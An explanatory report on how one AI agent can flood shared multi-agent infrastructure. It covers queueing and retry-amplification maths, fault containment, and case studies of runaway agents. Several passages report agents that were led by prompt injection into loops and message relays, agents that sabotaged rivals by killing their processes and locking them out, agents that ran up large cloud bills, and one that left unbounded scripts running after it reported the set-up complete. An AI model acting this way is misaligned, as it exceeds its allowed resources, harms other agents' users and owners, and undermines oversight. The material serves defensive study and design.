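# Containing a single misbehaving agent that floods shared multi-agent infrastructure

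## What does it mean for one agent to flood shared infrastructure?

An AI agent floods shared infrastructure when it uses so much of a channel, tool or quota that other agents get slow answers or none. The agent may be broken, tricked or hostile, and each of its requests may look ordinary. Engineers who built computer networks for cars and aircraft met the same failure decades ago, named it the "babbling idiot", and designed hardware and protocols to contain it.

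### What agents share

An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps by using tools, sending messages and calling application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request something from another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the usual design as a large language model inside software that runs it in a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The loop lets an agent try something else when a step fails. It also makes it easy for an agent to flood a service, because the loop keeps running at machine speed if the outcome never meets the condition for stopping.

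*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) says that agents can affect one another through direct communication or through changes to a shared environment. A flood can take either route. For example, an agent can use up a service that another agent needs without ever sending that agent a message.

Such sharing is already common in experiments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents hunting for software vulnerabilities while posting to one forum, and swarms of up to 80 agents building a game in a common code repository. Other agents share job queues, which are lists of tasks waiting for a machine to run them. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) lists graphics processor memory, network bandwidth and token quotas as other shared resources. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and a quota is a fixed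 allowance of tokens or calls per minute or day, which a whole team of agents may share.

An agent can also flood shared storage. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes shared memory stores in which software checks each new record for duplicates against millions of existing ones. An attacker who keeps adding records can exhaust computing power across an organisation. Agents' capacity to read each other's output is also a shared resource, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time and processing each token takes time and money. Anthropic's 45 agents reviewed each other's findings, so one agent posting hundreds of worthless reports would have left the others with less capacity to read the good ones.

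### Twenty agents and one search service

Suppose twenty agents share a search service with a capacity of 100 requests per second, the most it can finish in that time. Each agent normally sends 3 requests per second, so the offered load, the rate at which requests arrive, is 60 per second. This is below capacity, so the service answers every request.

Then one agent enters a loop and sends 200 requests per second. The other nineteen carry on as before. The offered load becomes

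19 × 3 + 200 = 257 requests per second.

The service can answer 100 of these. Suppose it drops the rest at random. Each request then has a 100/257 chance, or about 39%, of being answered. Together, the nineteen healthy agents fall from 57 answered requests per second to about 22, and the looping agent gets the other 78.

Random dropping treats all requests alike, so each sender receives capacity in proportion to what it sends, and the misbehaving agent gets more than three quarters of the service. The other agents have 39% of their requests answered, but the share of tasks they complete can be even lower. An agent that needs three answers to complete a task, and gives up at the first refusal, completes about 6% of its tasks (0.39 × 0.39 × 0.39). Most software retries instead, which adds more load.

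An agent can exceed its normal rate without harming the others. The healthy agents send 57 requests per second and the service can answer 100, so the looping agent could send 43, more than fourteen times its normal rate, before the service had to drop anything. Beyond that point, if the looping agent sends x requests per second, the healthy agents together get 57 × 100/(57 + x) answers per second. At x = 1,000, they get about 5. Whether a given rate is a flood therefore depends on the capacity of the service and on what everyone else is sending.

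Counting requests measures load well only when the requests require about the same amount of computation. *From Thinker to Society* describes "sponge" inputs, queries that an attacker crafts to force a model into its slowest computation. A modest number of these queries can create a very large load.

A quota fails differently from a service with a fixed speed. Suppose the twenty agents also had a daily allowance of 5.184 million answered searches, enough for 60 per second all day. If the loop starts at midnight and the service answers 100 per second, the allowance runs out after 14.4 hours. All twenty agents then get nothing until the next midnight, even if somebody stops the looping agent a minute after the allowance runs out.

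A service can also be overloaded without any single agent being responsible. If all twenty agents sent 6 requests per second, the offered load would be 120 and the service would drop one request in six, though no agent stood out from the rest. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of joint over-demand from monopolisation, in which a few agents capture most of a resource. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that exhausts a shared pool of API credits well before the daily reset, although each agent is only doing its own task. In one experiment, Anthropic's agents also collectively overloaded a job queue. Cutting off one sender can stop a flood that comes from that sender, but it does little to relieve a shortage that all the agents cause together.

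### The owner's bill and everyone else's loss

If the service charges a tenth of a cent for each answer, the looping agent's searches raise its owner's bill from about $11 an hour to about $280. The other nineteen agents' bills fall because they get fewer answers, but their owners are left with unfinished work, a loss that the bills don't show.

Either harm can occur without the other. An agent that loops at 40 requests per second multiplies its owner's bill by thirteen but does not harm the other agents, because the offered load of 97 requests per second is still within capacity. On a free or flat-rate service, an agent sending 200 requests per second leaves little capacity for the others but adds nothing to its owner's bill. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks for language-model software, names economic loss and denial of service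 as separate consequences. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* mentions both denial of service and "denial of wallet", a common term for running up a victim's bill.

A large bill is not evidence of a fault, either. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports deliberately spending $20,000 on API calls for 16 agents working in one codebase. The agents produced a compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

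The two harms fall on different people. An owner has a reason to watch the bill and can switch the agent off. The people who depend on the other nineteen agents may not know that the looping agent exists or have any authority over it. The financial harm can also spread. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes false cost estimates passing from one agent to others, which then waste their own budgets.

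### The babbling idiot

In the older engineering literature, the sender is a node, a computer on a shared network or bus (a common line that all the nodes use to send and receive). Broster and Burns, in *The Babbling Idiot in Event-triggered Real-time Systems*, start from the commission fault, in which a node sends a message too early or when it should have sent none. A babbling idiot is a node that does this repeatedly and so starves the correct nodes of bandwidth.

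In their own analysis, Broster and Burns use a stricter rule, under which a single early message counts as flooding because it can delay others in a way that the timing calculations did not allow for. They also disregard whether the message's content is correct. This also applies to AI agents, since all 200 of the looping agent's searches may be well formed and permitted.

The idea of a message that should not have been sent is harder to apply to AI agents. On some buses each node has a time slot, a recurring interval in which only that node may send, and any message outside the slot is plainly wrong. Other buses let nodes send when something happens. Broster and Burns acknowledge that nobody can then specify exactly when a message is due, which makes babbling much harder to detect. AI agents are like nodes on these buses, since no timetable exists for how often a research task should call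 a search engine. Their paper *An Analysable Bus-Guardian for Event-Triggered Communication* has a looser description that fits agents better, "faulty nodes which erroneously consume extra resource".

### Three causes, and why a design must name them

The simplest cause is an accidental malfunction. A program misreads an error message, or a stopping condition is never met, and the agent repeats itself.

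An outsider can also manipulate a sound agent. In a prompt injection, somebody plants instructions in text that the agent reads as part of its work, and the agent follows them. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that documented 506 injection attempts in 72 hours. One participant left 60 duplicate posts addressed to any AI agent reading them, with API calls embedded in the text. A single call is a nuisance, but an agent that followed an instruction to keep making the call would become a babbling idiot, flooding the API with requests under valid credentials.

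Finally, the agent itself may be hostile. Somebody may have built it to do damage, but an agent can also turn hostile without being built for it. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model contradictory orders to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. They sabotaged one another, in some cases with scripts that repeatedly found and killed the rivals' processes. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate four kinds of risk, including attempts to undermine coexisting agents for advantage.

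All three causes can produce the same 200 requests per second, and they might look the same in a server log for the first minute. After that, they can behave very differently. A plain loop keeps sending the same request under the same name. Planted text can reach many agents, so more than one agent may soon be sending faulty traffic. A hostile agent can choose the requests that use the most resources, or pose as several agents (called a Sybil attack in security research).

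A defence that works against a plain loop may therefore fail against an attacker, so its designers must state which of the two it is meant to stop. Safety engineers do this in a fault hypothesis, which lists the kinds and number of faults a system must tolerate. Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, calls it the most important document in the design of a fault-tolerant system. Without it, designers do not know which faults to address, and testers do not know which ones the system should tolerate.

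The number of components a system needs depends on how they are assumed to fail. According to Kopetz, surviving k faulty components requires k + 1 components if a faulty one always falls silent, and 3k + 1 if it may do anything, so a single fault requires either two components or four. A babbling node violates the first assumption because it does not fall silent.

Kopetz also asks how far the assumptions hold in reality, which he calls assumption coverage. Even a flawless design can be only as dependable as its assumption coverage allows. For example, a design might perfectly contain any one agent, at any sending rate, if the agent uses only one identity, but give very little protection against an agent with ten.

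### Names for the parts of a defence

A fault-containment region is a set of parts that may fail together but whose fault does not damage parts outside it. Kopetz warns that a shared resource, such as a common power supply or clock, can undo the separation between regions. The search service in the example is such a resource, so for searching, all twenty agents are in one region, because a fault in any of them reaches the rest.

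Engineers have several devices for drawing the boundary more tightly:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Guardian | A component separate from the sender that blocks whatever the sender is not entitled to send |
| Rate limit | A cap on how much one identity may send in a given time |
| Token bucket | A rate limit with a steady refill rate r and a burst allowance b; its "tokens" are permissions to send, unrelated to pieces of text |
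| Fair queueing | A scheduler that divides capacity among senders, so that one sender's backlog delays mainly itself |
| Circuit breaker | A switch that stops calls after repeated failures and later tests whether to resume them |

Writers use terms differently, "circuit breaker" most of all. Reid and colleagues use it for any automated halt that limits the consequences of a failure, including pausing an entire market.

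The guardian is the oldest of these ideas in the bus literature. Broster and Burns trace it to FTMP, a fault-tolerant aircraft computer from 1978. Kopetz and Bauer, in *The Time-Triggered Architecture*, report that extensive fault-injection experiments showed that a guardian is needed, and they insist that it be independent of the node it monitors. Ideally it has its own clock and power supply, so that whatever breaks the node does not also break the guardian.

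## How does one agent's excess become a failure for everyone?

In the twenty-agent example, the search service dropped excess requests immediately. Most services queue requests first, so one agent can slow the others down well before the service refuses any requests. The problem can then spread to agents that never use the service and continue after the flooding agent stops.

### Delays before refusals

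The standard simple model of a queue is called M/M/1. One server handles requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, independently of each other, at an average rate λ. The server finishes them at an average rate μ, and the time that each one takes is also random (it follows an exponential distribution). The average wait before the server starts on a request is

W = ρ / (μ − λ), where ρ = λ/μ is the share of capacity in use.

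The search service finishes 100 requests per second, so μ = 100 and a request takes 10 milliseconds on average once its turn comes. The nineteen healthy agents send 57 per second between them. The wait then depends on what the twentieth agent sends:

| Load (share of capacity) | Twentieth agent sends | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 per second | 15 ms |
| 90% | 33 per second | 90 ms |
| 99% | 42 per second | 990 ms |

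When the twentieth agent sends 42 requests per second, the service still drops no requests, but every agent waits 66 times as long as normal. An agent that makes 50 searches one after another waits a total of less than a second in the queue at normal load, and about 50 seconds at 99% load.

The formula doesn't apply at 100% or above, because the queue never reaches a steady length. At 257 requests per second, it grows by 157 every second. After a minute, 9,420 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 94 seconds. If the looping agent stops at that point, the service has 43 requests per second of spare capacity and needs another 219 seconds to clear the backlog, even if nobody retries.

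The model's other assumptions also fit AI agents badly, and they can make its estimated waits too long or too short. Some requests take far longer than others. The more general Pollaczek–Khinchine formula accounts for this by multiplying the M/M/1 wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the service time divided by its mean. M/M/1 has c = 1. If a few very slow searches raised c to 3, every wait in the table would be five times longer. Bursts also lengthen waits, for example when a coordinator starts ten workers at the same moment.

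However, when a service runs at 99% of capacity, its queue takes several minutes to reach its average length, so a ten-second loop does less harm than the table suggests. An agent that waits for each answer before sending its next request also slows down when the service does. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, therefore combine queueing models with simulators and service emulators to predict when a service is at risk of a lasting overload.

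### Agents that wait for other agents

*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that agents spend most of a long task waiting for replies from language models. An agent that waits synchronously does nothing else until the reply arrives, so a delay at the model also stops the agent's work.

Suppose some healthy agents never search. They get their assignments from a coordinator, which runs one search per assignment and normally takes a second for each. During the flood the service drops 61% of requests, so the coordinator needs 2.57 attempts on average. If it waits ten seconds before treating an attempt as lost, each assignment takes nearly 17 seconds on average. If the agents depend on getting one assignment per second, their output falls by about 94%, even though they share no tool with the looping agent.

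Limits on simultaneous connections can have the same effect. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proxy, a program that passes requests from agents to a model provider's API. By default it lets five requests to Anthropic's API run at once, and each keeps its place until the response ends. Five stalled responses would hold up every agent behind the proxy, including those with very short requests.

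Agents can also wait for each other in a circle. If the coordinator is waiting for a worker's report and the worker is waiting for the coordinator's approval, neither will continue, even after the search service recovers. A timeout breaks the circle, but only if the agent can carry on after a failed call, and many can't. In April 2026 Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 coding agents on one API key, and three died when their connections failed during a brief stall. Each had used about 45,000 tokens and lost its whole task. No single agent had flooded anything, and the team estimates that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures.

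*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a blockage spreads when an attacker causes it. The attacker gave one randomly chosen agent an instruction that kept it producing useless output and passing the instruction on. In groups of ten, between 30% and 92% of the agents were blocked, depending on the model and the software framework. When all messages went through one central agent, the attack blocked 92–98% of the group and peaked after about four turns, compared with 67–75% and about six turns when the connections were random.

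The models in these tests, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The difference between arrangements is more likely to hold, because a central agent connects directly to every other agent. If it stalled, it would also leave the most agents waiting.

### How one request becomes many

The looping agent sends all 200 requests per second itself, but delegation can produce the same load without any agent exceeding its normal rate. If an agent starts four sub-agents, each of those starts four more, and each of those 16 starts another four, there are 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 sub-agents. Together with the original agent, they send 255 requests per second at the usual rate of 3 each. Agyemang and colleagues compare this to a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the computer runs out of resources.

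Agents can also multiply work by relaying messages. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents acted on behalf of people. In one test, an attacker sent an agent a message with instructions to hand over private data and forward the message to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, came back to the first and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

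That single message caused over 100 calls to language models, or about eight a minute, which would not overload a large service. But the owners had to pay for the calls, and the relay consumed some of the agents' tool budgets, which may have left too little for other tasks. Traffic stayed low because each agent forwarded the message to only one other. If each had forwarded it to two, the tenth round alone would have contained 1,024 copies.

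Another of the platform's tests came closer to flooding a channel. The attacker got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few more to join in. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. The platform enforced a 30-minute delay between posts, but these comments were all under a single post.

Retries multiply work when several layers of software each retry failed requests. If each of d layers makes up to r retries and every attempt fails, the service at the bottom receives (r + 1)^d attempts for one original request. OpenAI's Python library retries twice by default, as Zhang and Wang note. If two more layers below it did the same, the service could receive one request 3³ = 27 times. With three retries per layer, it could receive the request 64 times.

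The multiplication is smaller when some attempts succeed. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound of

((1 − p^(r+1)) / (1 − p))^d,

where p is the chance that an attempt fails. With three layers and three retries each, this is 2.85 at p = 0.3 and 6.59 at p = 0.5. At the 61% failure rate in the twenty-agent example it is about 11. The extra attempts then raise p, which causes still more retries.

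Spacing out the retries in each layer does not stop this. IEEE Computer Society's *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* traces the problem to services that handle each retry in isolation, and recommends limiting the total number of retries each layer may send.

An AI agent is another layer, but its r isn't set in a configuration file, because the model decides whether to repeat a tool call that timed out. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested such decisions on four synthetic software-engineering tasks. When the tool description was vague about the tool's guarantees, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often if "retry" was the first option listed. A detail as irrelevant as the order of the options can therefore change how much load agents add to a struggling service.

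### An overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave the name "metastable failure" to an overload that continues after its cause has gone. A trigger overloads the system, and a feedback loop, called the sustaining effect, keeps it overloaded. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) covers 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. One outage at IBM lasted over three days, and metastable failures caused at least 4 of Amazon Web Services' 15 major outages in a decade.

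Suppose the looping agent stops after a minute. The other nineteen agents still send L = 57 new requests per second and try each one up to four times. Whether the service recovers depends on what it does with requests it can't answer in time.

If the service rejects excess requests immediately and at almost no cost, retries cannot keep it overloaded. Let p be the chance that it rejects an attempt. A request needs a second attempt with probability p, a third with probability p² and a fourth with probability p³, so the service receives L(1 + p + p² + p³) attempts per second. It answers a share 1 − p of these, which comes to

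L(1 − p⁴).

This can never exceed L, which is 57 per second. An overloaded service would answer 100 per second, so the overload cannot continue once the looping agent is gone.

Retries even help the healthy agents while the flood lasts. If the looping agent keeps sending 200 requests per second, retries raise the healthy agents' answered requests from 22 to about 42 per second, and the looping agent gets fewer answers. The total load rises from 257 to about 347 requests per second. Each owner therefore has a good reason to allow retries, even if retries harm the service.

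The calculation depends on rejections using few resources. *Handling Overload*, a chapter of an O'Reilly book on how Google runs its services, says that rejecting a request usually takes far fewer resources than answering it. There are exceptions, such as a simple memory lookup, which takes almost as many resources to reject as to perform.

The outcome is very different if the service puts every request in a queue and works through them all. Suppose that senders give up after ten seconds and try again. Once more than 1,000 requests are waiting, a new one can't get its answer in time, and the flood reaches that point in less than seven seconds. The service doesn't know that the senders have left, so it still processes the abandoned requests. Every request now uses all four attempts, and demand is

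4 × 57 = 228 requests per second

against a capacity of 100. The looping agent has gone, but the queue keeps growing by 128 requests every second. The service is fully busy and none of its answers reach anyone who is still waiting.

The outcome depends heavily on how long the flood lasts. If the loop had stopped after five seconds, 785 requests would have been waiting. All of them would have received answers within eight seconds, nobody would have retried, and the queue would have emptied in about 18 seconds.

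Huang and colleagues show that a system always recovers if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. For the search service, that limit is 100/4 = 25 requests per second. At 57 requests per second, the service is in what they call the vulnerable state, where it works normally until a large enough disturbance makes it fail. Operators often choose to run systems in this state because keeping most of the capacity idle is expensive.

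Zhang and Wang produced this kind of failure on a real language-model server. They ran vLLM, a program for serving models, on one graphics processor and sent it requests at 60% of its capacity, the same share as in the example. They raised the rate to 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, then returned it to 60% for twelve minutes. Clients abandoned each attempt after 120 seconds and tried each request up to four times.

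With retries on and no other controls, none of the requests sent in those last twelve minutes received a complete answer on any of the three models tested. On the model studied most closely, the server was completing work at over 95% of its capacity for most of that time. With retries off, it recovered in eight or nine minutes. With retries on, all three models recovered from a smaller surge of 1.5 times capacity. That surge left 54 seconds of work waiting, well inside the 120-second timeout, while the larger one left 182 seconds.

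Both the worked example and the experiment assume that new requests keep arriving however badly the service is doing. Synchronous agents, however, wait for an answer before making a new request. If each of the nineteen made one search at a time, at most nineteen requests could be unanswered. Repeating each of them every ten seconds would add about two requests per second, and the queue would drain. Zhang and Wang did not test such clients. A lasting overload needs a source of work that doesn't slow down, such as users who keep submitting tasks, scheduled jobs, or agents that start more sub-agents when progress is slow.

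Some metastable failures involve no overload. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. The paper attributes such failures to components that disturb one another as each tries to stabilise itself.

### What ends the overload

Operators shed load, meaning they deliberately refused some requests, in over half of the incidents Huang and colleagues studied, though they often struggled to judge how much to refuse. To get below the safe level of 25 requests per second, the search service would have to refuse more than 32 of the 57 new requests arriving each second until the backlog cleared. Adding capacity raises the safe level, but the service would need capacity for more than 228 requests per second to be safe at its normal load. Tavori,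 Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) also warn in *RetryGuard* that retry storms can increase costs where software adds capacity automatically.

Another remedy is to tell the service when a sender gives up, so that it can cancel the work. This would be enough for the search service, because a search takes 10 milliseconds and any request that reached the front of the queue before its deadline would almost certainly get an answer. But in Zhang and Wang's tests with both cancellation and retries on, the language-model server answered only 13–38% of the requests that arrived after the surge. A typical answer took 4.5 seconds even at light load, while retries typically reached the processor less than half a second before their deadline, so the server started on them and then had to abandon them.

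A retry budget caps retries as a share of traffic. Slides from a conference talk published by USENIX (2018) give the example of capping retries at 10% of outgoing requests. With that cap, the nineteen healthy agents could send at most 57/0.9, or about 63, requests per second, and the safe level would rise from 25 to 90.

Zhang and Wang tested a similar budget, which restored service on all three models but did little for the requests that had arrived during the surge. On the most closely studied model, only about half of those requests ever received an answer, roughly the same as with no control. With coalescing, which attaches each retry to the work already under way for the same request, all of them received answers, though a third to a half came late. Coalescing is the better choice for an agent that can't finish its task without the answer.

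Exponential backoff makes a sender wait longer after each failure, and jitter adds a random amount so that senders don't all retry at once. In Agyemang and colleagues' proxy, the wait doubles after each failed attempt up to a maximum, and jitter adds at most one base delay. With a base delay of one second, the first three waits are 1–2, 2–3 and 4–5 seconds.

In *ContinuityBench* (2026), a hundred requests switched to a backup model provider at once when the main one failed, and each retried exactly two seconds after a refusal, without jitter. A hundred senders on that schedule can make 3,000 attempts a minute, and the paper gives 15 a minute as an example of a backup provider's limit. The requests stayed locked out of the backup. Overload had spread from one provider to another. This fits Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, which names overload as the most common cause of failures that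 set off further failures.

Backoff delays retries but doesn't reduce their number unless senders give up sooner. It helps when the delays are long enough for the queue to drain. In a simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, where clients retried indefinitely, switching to exponential backoff removed the failure. Serving first attempts before retries worked even better because it avoided the extra delay. But in the twenty-agent example, waits of about one, two and four seconds would help little because the backlog takes 219 seconds to clear. Zhang and Wang's clients waited a random 0.25 to 3 seconds before each retry, and the overload persisted.

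Banning retries would not suit agents either. In tests with a simulated API, Agyemang and colleagues found that 72–100% of agents failed when ten or more ran without coordination. Their proxy cut this to 0–18%, and its own retries made the biggest difference. With only a limit on simultaneous requests, about 82% of agents still failed in one scenario. The tests favoured retries because the team had programmed the simulated agents to die at the first unrecoverable error, but the coding agents they lost in April had failed in the same way.

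A proxy that makes the retries can count them and spread them out, and a circuit breaker can stop them if failures continue. Retries that an agent chooses to make are harder to count. OpenAI's library numbers its own retries, but an agent that rewords its search and sends it again has made a new request, which a budget that covers only numbered retries would let through.

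## Has a single AI agent done this, and how much harm did it do?

Single AI agents have run out of control and cost their owners thousands of dollars within a day. There is much less evidence that one agent's flood starved other agents. In the clearest case of agents' shared service being overloaded, many agents sent the excess requests. In another test, a person overloaded the mail server.

### Bills that single agents ran up

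The largest bill, about $50,000, went to an unnamed financial-services company whose agent made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. The company had deployed the agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger, and no attacker was involved. When the agent came to a corrupted null value (a null normally marks an empty field), its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person for help.

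These figures work out to just over 4 calls per second, at about $3.33 per call. The healthy agents in the twenty-agent example send 3 requests per second, so the accounting agent's rate was unremarkable, and a per-second request limit might not have stopped it. The bill was so large because each call cost more than 3,000 times as much as a search in the example.

The agent probably also made many of its calls at the same time. A large language model usually takes seconds to reply, so if the calls went to one, many must have overlapped. Churchill describes each attempted correction as another burst of calls.

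A case from May 2026 involved a smaller bill but has a more public record. DN42 is a network run by hobbyists who want to practise the technology behind the internet's backbone. They link their computers through virtual private networks and pass each other's traffic along. In *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, Lan Tian (2026) describes an agent that asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. The agent said it had a deadline the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire.

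The agent had full access to its operator's AWS account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). It decided the job required five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5 gigabit-per-second connection, plus load balancers. It then applied its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894.

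People who discussed the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work, and the original bill would have paid for that server for about 109 years. Lan Tian's account also describes attempts to gaslight the agent and waste its AWS traffic, so some of the people the agent dealt with may have added to the cost.

The operator bore the reported financial loss, but the agent's plan could have harmed the network too. The plan was to scan at 20 gigabits per second, and most DN42 nodes run on small rented servers. A newcomer's traffic enters the network through the members it connects to, so a scan at full speed could have swamped those members' links before it reached anyone else. Lan Tian says scans are fairly common on DN42 and many members don't object to them, but this one was unusual for its scale.

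The members lost time to the agent, and it was not the only one asking for their attention. One member complained in the chat about a "recent surge of llm registrations". The community banned the agent and adopted a rule that only real people could take part. That rule also shut out better-behaved agents, such as one that had submitted a correct registration two months earlier.

The operator learned of the problem from a card charge because AWS billing data can lag by up to 24 hours. AWS's budget controls use the same delayed data, so they act after the money is spent. AWS logs new servers within minutes, as InfoQ points out, but somebody has to set up an alert for them. If the accounting agent had continued at its reported rate for 24 hours, it would have cost its owner at least $1.2 million.

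InfoQ discusses the DN42 bill alongside a $14,000 charge that a three-person agency received for a single day, when its normal AWS bill was $10 to $15 a month. That charge came from attackers who had stolen the agency's access keys and used them to run Claude models, not from a runaway agent. The agency could not have told from the bill alone whether a thief or a looping agent was responsible.

### Loops that end and programs that don't

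*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tried to break a small group of agents, including by trying to make them loop. The agents ran around the clock and had email accounts, shared channels on the chat service Discord and permission to run any command on their own machines.

One loop was unintentional. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and the agent kept replying to messages it had already answered because the instruction had no stopping condition. The team revised the instruction over several days and finally restricted the agent to unread messages. This is babbling on a very small scale, since each reply might have been reasonable on its own but went to someone who already had an answer.

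In another apparent loop, a person was prompting the two agents every few messages. Their owner was watching the conversation but couldn't tell it from a runaway exchange. The owner panicked and took down one of the agents, called Flux. The team discovered the prompting only later.

The team then made four attempts to cause a real loop, using Flux and an agent called Ash:

1. A researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited longer between checks each time and stopped after about three minutes.
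2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into the very file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. When the researcher asked about doing this for ten files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and scripts that would be hard to stop. It left the existing ones running.
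3. The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare the two. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.
4. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They continued for about an hour, designing a coordination protocol along the way, and then stopped the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. Flux had also created a job that would check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

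The researcher who gave these instructions did not own either agent, so an outsider could use the owners' computing resources just by asking. But the harm was small, and Shapira and colleagues don't report that anyone else lost service. Ash and Flux both ran on the same model, Kimi K2.5, and the team ignored the security recommendations for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, which advise against letting untrusted people message them. The team was looking for examples of failure, so its tests show that such loops can happen but not how common they are, especially with newer models.

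An attacker can get more reliable results. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which prompt injection caused endless loops of actions with a success rate of over 80%.

All the conversations in the four attempts ended without outside help, but the scripts and the message-checking job had no end point. Switching off an agent's model may therefore leave its programs running. Those programs can also send requests much faster than the agent itself. An agent that takes two seconds to choose each action can make 30 calls a minute. In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents' background programs sent 30 requests per second, 60 times that rate.

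Agents also can't always stop responding after saying they will. In another test by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher pressed Ash to leave a Discord server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever somebody new addressed it. It had no way to filter incoming messages or halt its processing.

### Cases in which others lost service

The accounting agent's loop ran up a bill and also disrupted live business transactions. Churchill blames the disruption on the agent's direct write access to the company's billing databases, so overload may not have been the cause. An agent that keeps changing live records can interfere with transactions even when the database has spare capacity. If that happened here, allowing the agent only to propose changes would have prevented the disruption, while slowing it down would only have reduced it.

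In the mail-server case, the server was clearly overloaded, but a human sent the emails. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember their conversations with her. Each agent created a file about her and added to it after every exchange, without telling its owner that the file was using more and more storage. The researcher then sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes. After the tenth, the owner confirmed that the mail server was in a denial-of-service state.

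Shapira and colleagues present the growing files and the emails as one case study, but the researcher sent the attachments, so the outage is not an example of an agent flooding a server. It does show how little traffic a small server can take, since ten attachments come to about 100 megabytes, which an agent with an email tool could send just as easily. The team stopped at that point and did not test whether the agents' files alone could have exhausted the storage.

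In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, by contrast, agents were the senders and many of them were at fault. Anthropic asked the agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that polled the system with repeated job requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

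A single program polling 30 times per second would need more than 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, and ten would need about two and a quarter hours. Anthropic attributes the flood to agents making the same choice in the same situation, each trying to get its own jobs through the overload they were causing together.

In the twenty-agent example, the effect of the same polling rate would depend heavily on how many agents used it. If one agent polled the search service 30 times per second and the others behaved normally, the offered load would be 87 requests per second, which is below the capacity of 100, but the average wait would rise from 15 to about 67 milliseconds. If all twenty agents polled at that rate, the offered load would be 600 requests per second and the service would have to refuse five out of six, while cutting off one agent would only reduce the load to 570.

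It's unclear how many jobs Anthropic's agents lost to the flood. The acceptance rate was low partly because the programs sent repeated requests about the same job, and each request counted toward the total. The system might not have accepted many more than 117 jobs even if the agents had polled once a minute. Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum to agree on protocols, but says whether this works would depend on their instructions, their motivations and how readily the model collaborates.

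A shared resource can also clog when each agent sends little. In the experiment where swarms built a game, 80 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests (proposals to merge changes into the shared code) in 12 hours, or about one per agent per hour. The agents merged few of them. Proposals often conflicted with each other, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running newer models merged most of theirs, so the backlog came more from poor coordination than from the number of proposals.

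In the clearest cases of one agent depriving others of a shared machine, the agent revoked their access rather than flooding the machine. In many runs of the experiment that gave agents contradictory orders to rewrite a program, one agent won this way, for example by locking the others' accounts or blocking their remote logins. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some of these an agent had first locked the others out and then restored their access.

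A rate limit would not prevent such a lockout, because an agent with administrator rights can carry it out with only a few commands.

### How strong the evidence is

| Case | Who sent the excess | Reported harm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | One agent | Owner's bill and disrupted transactions | Consultants' report on an unnamed company, retold in a newsletter |
| DN42 scan | One agent | Owner's bill and members' time | Account by a network member, with public messages |
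| Chat loops | One or two agents, on a researcher's instructions | Owners' computing resources | Published case study with logs |
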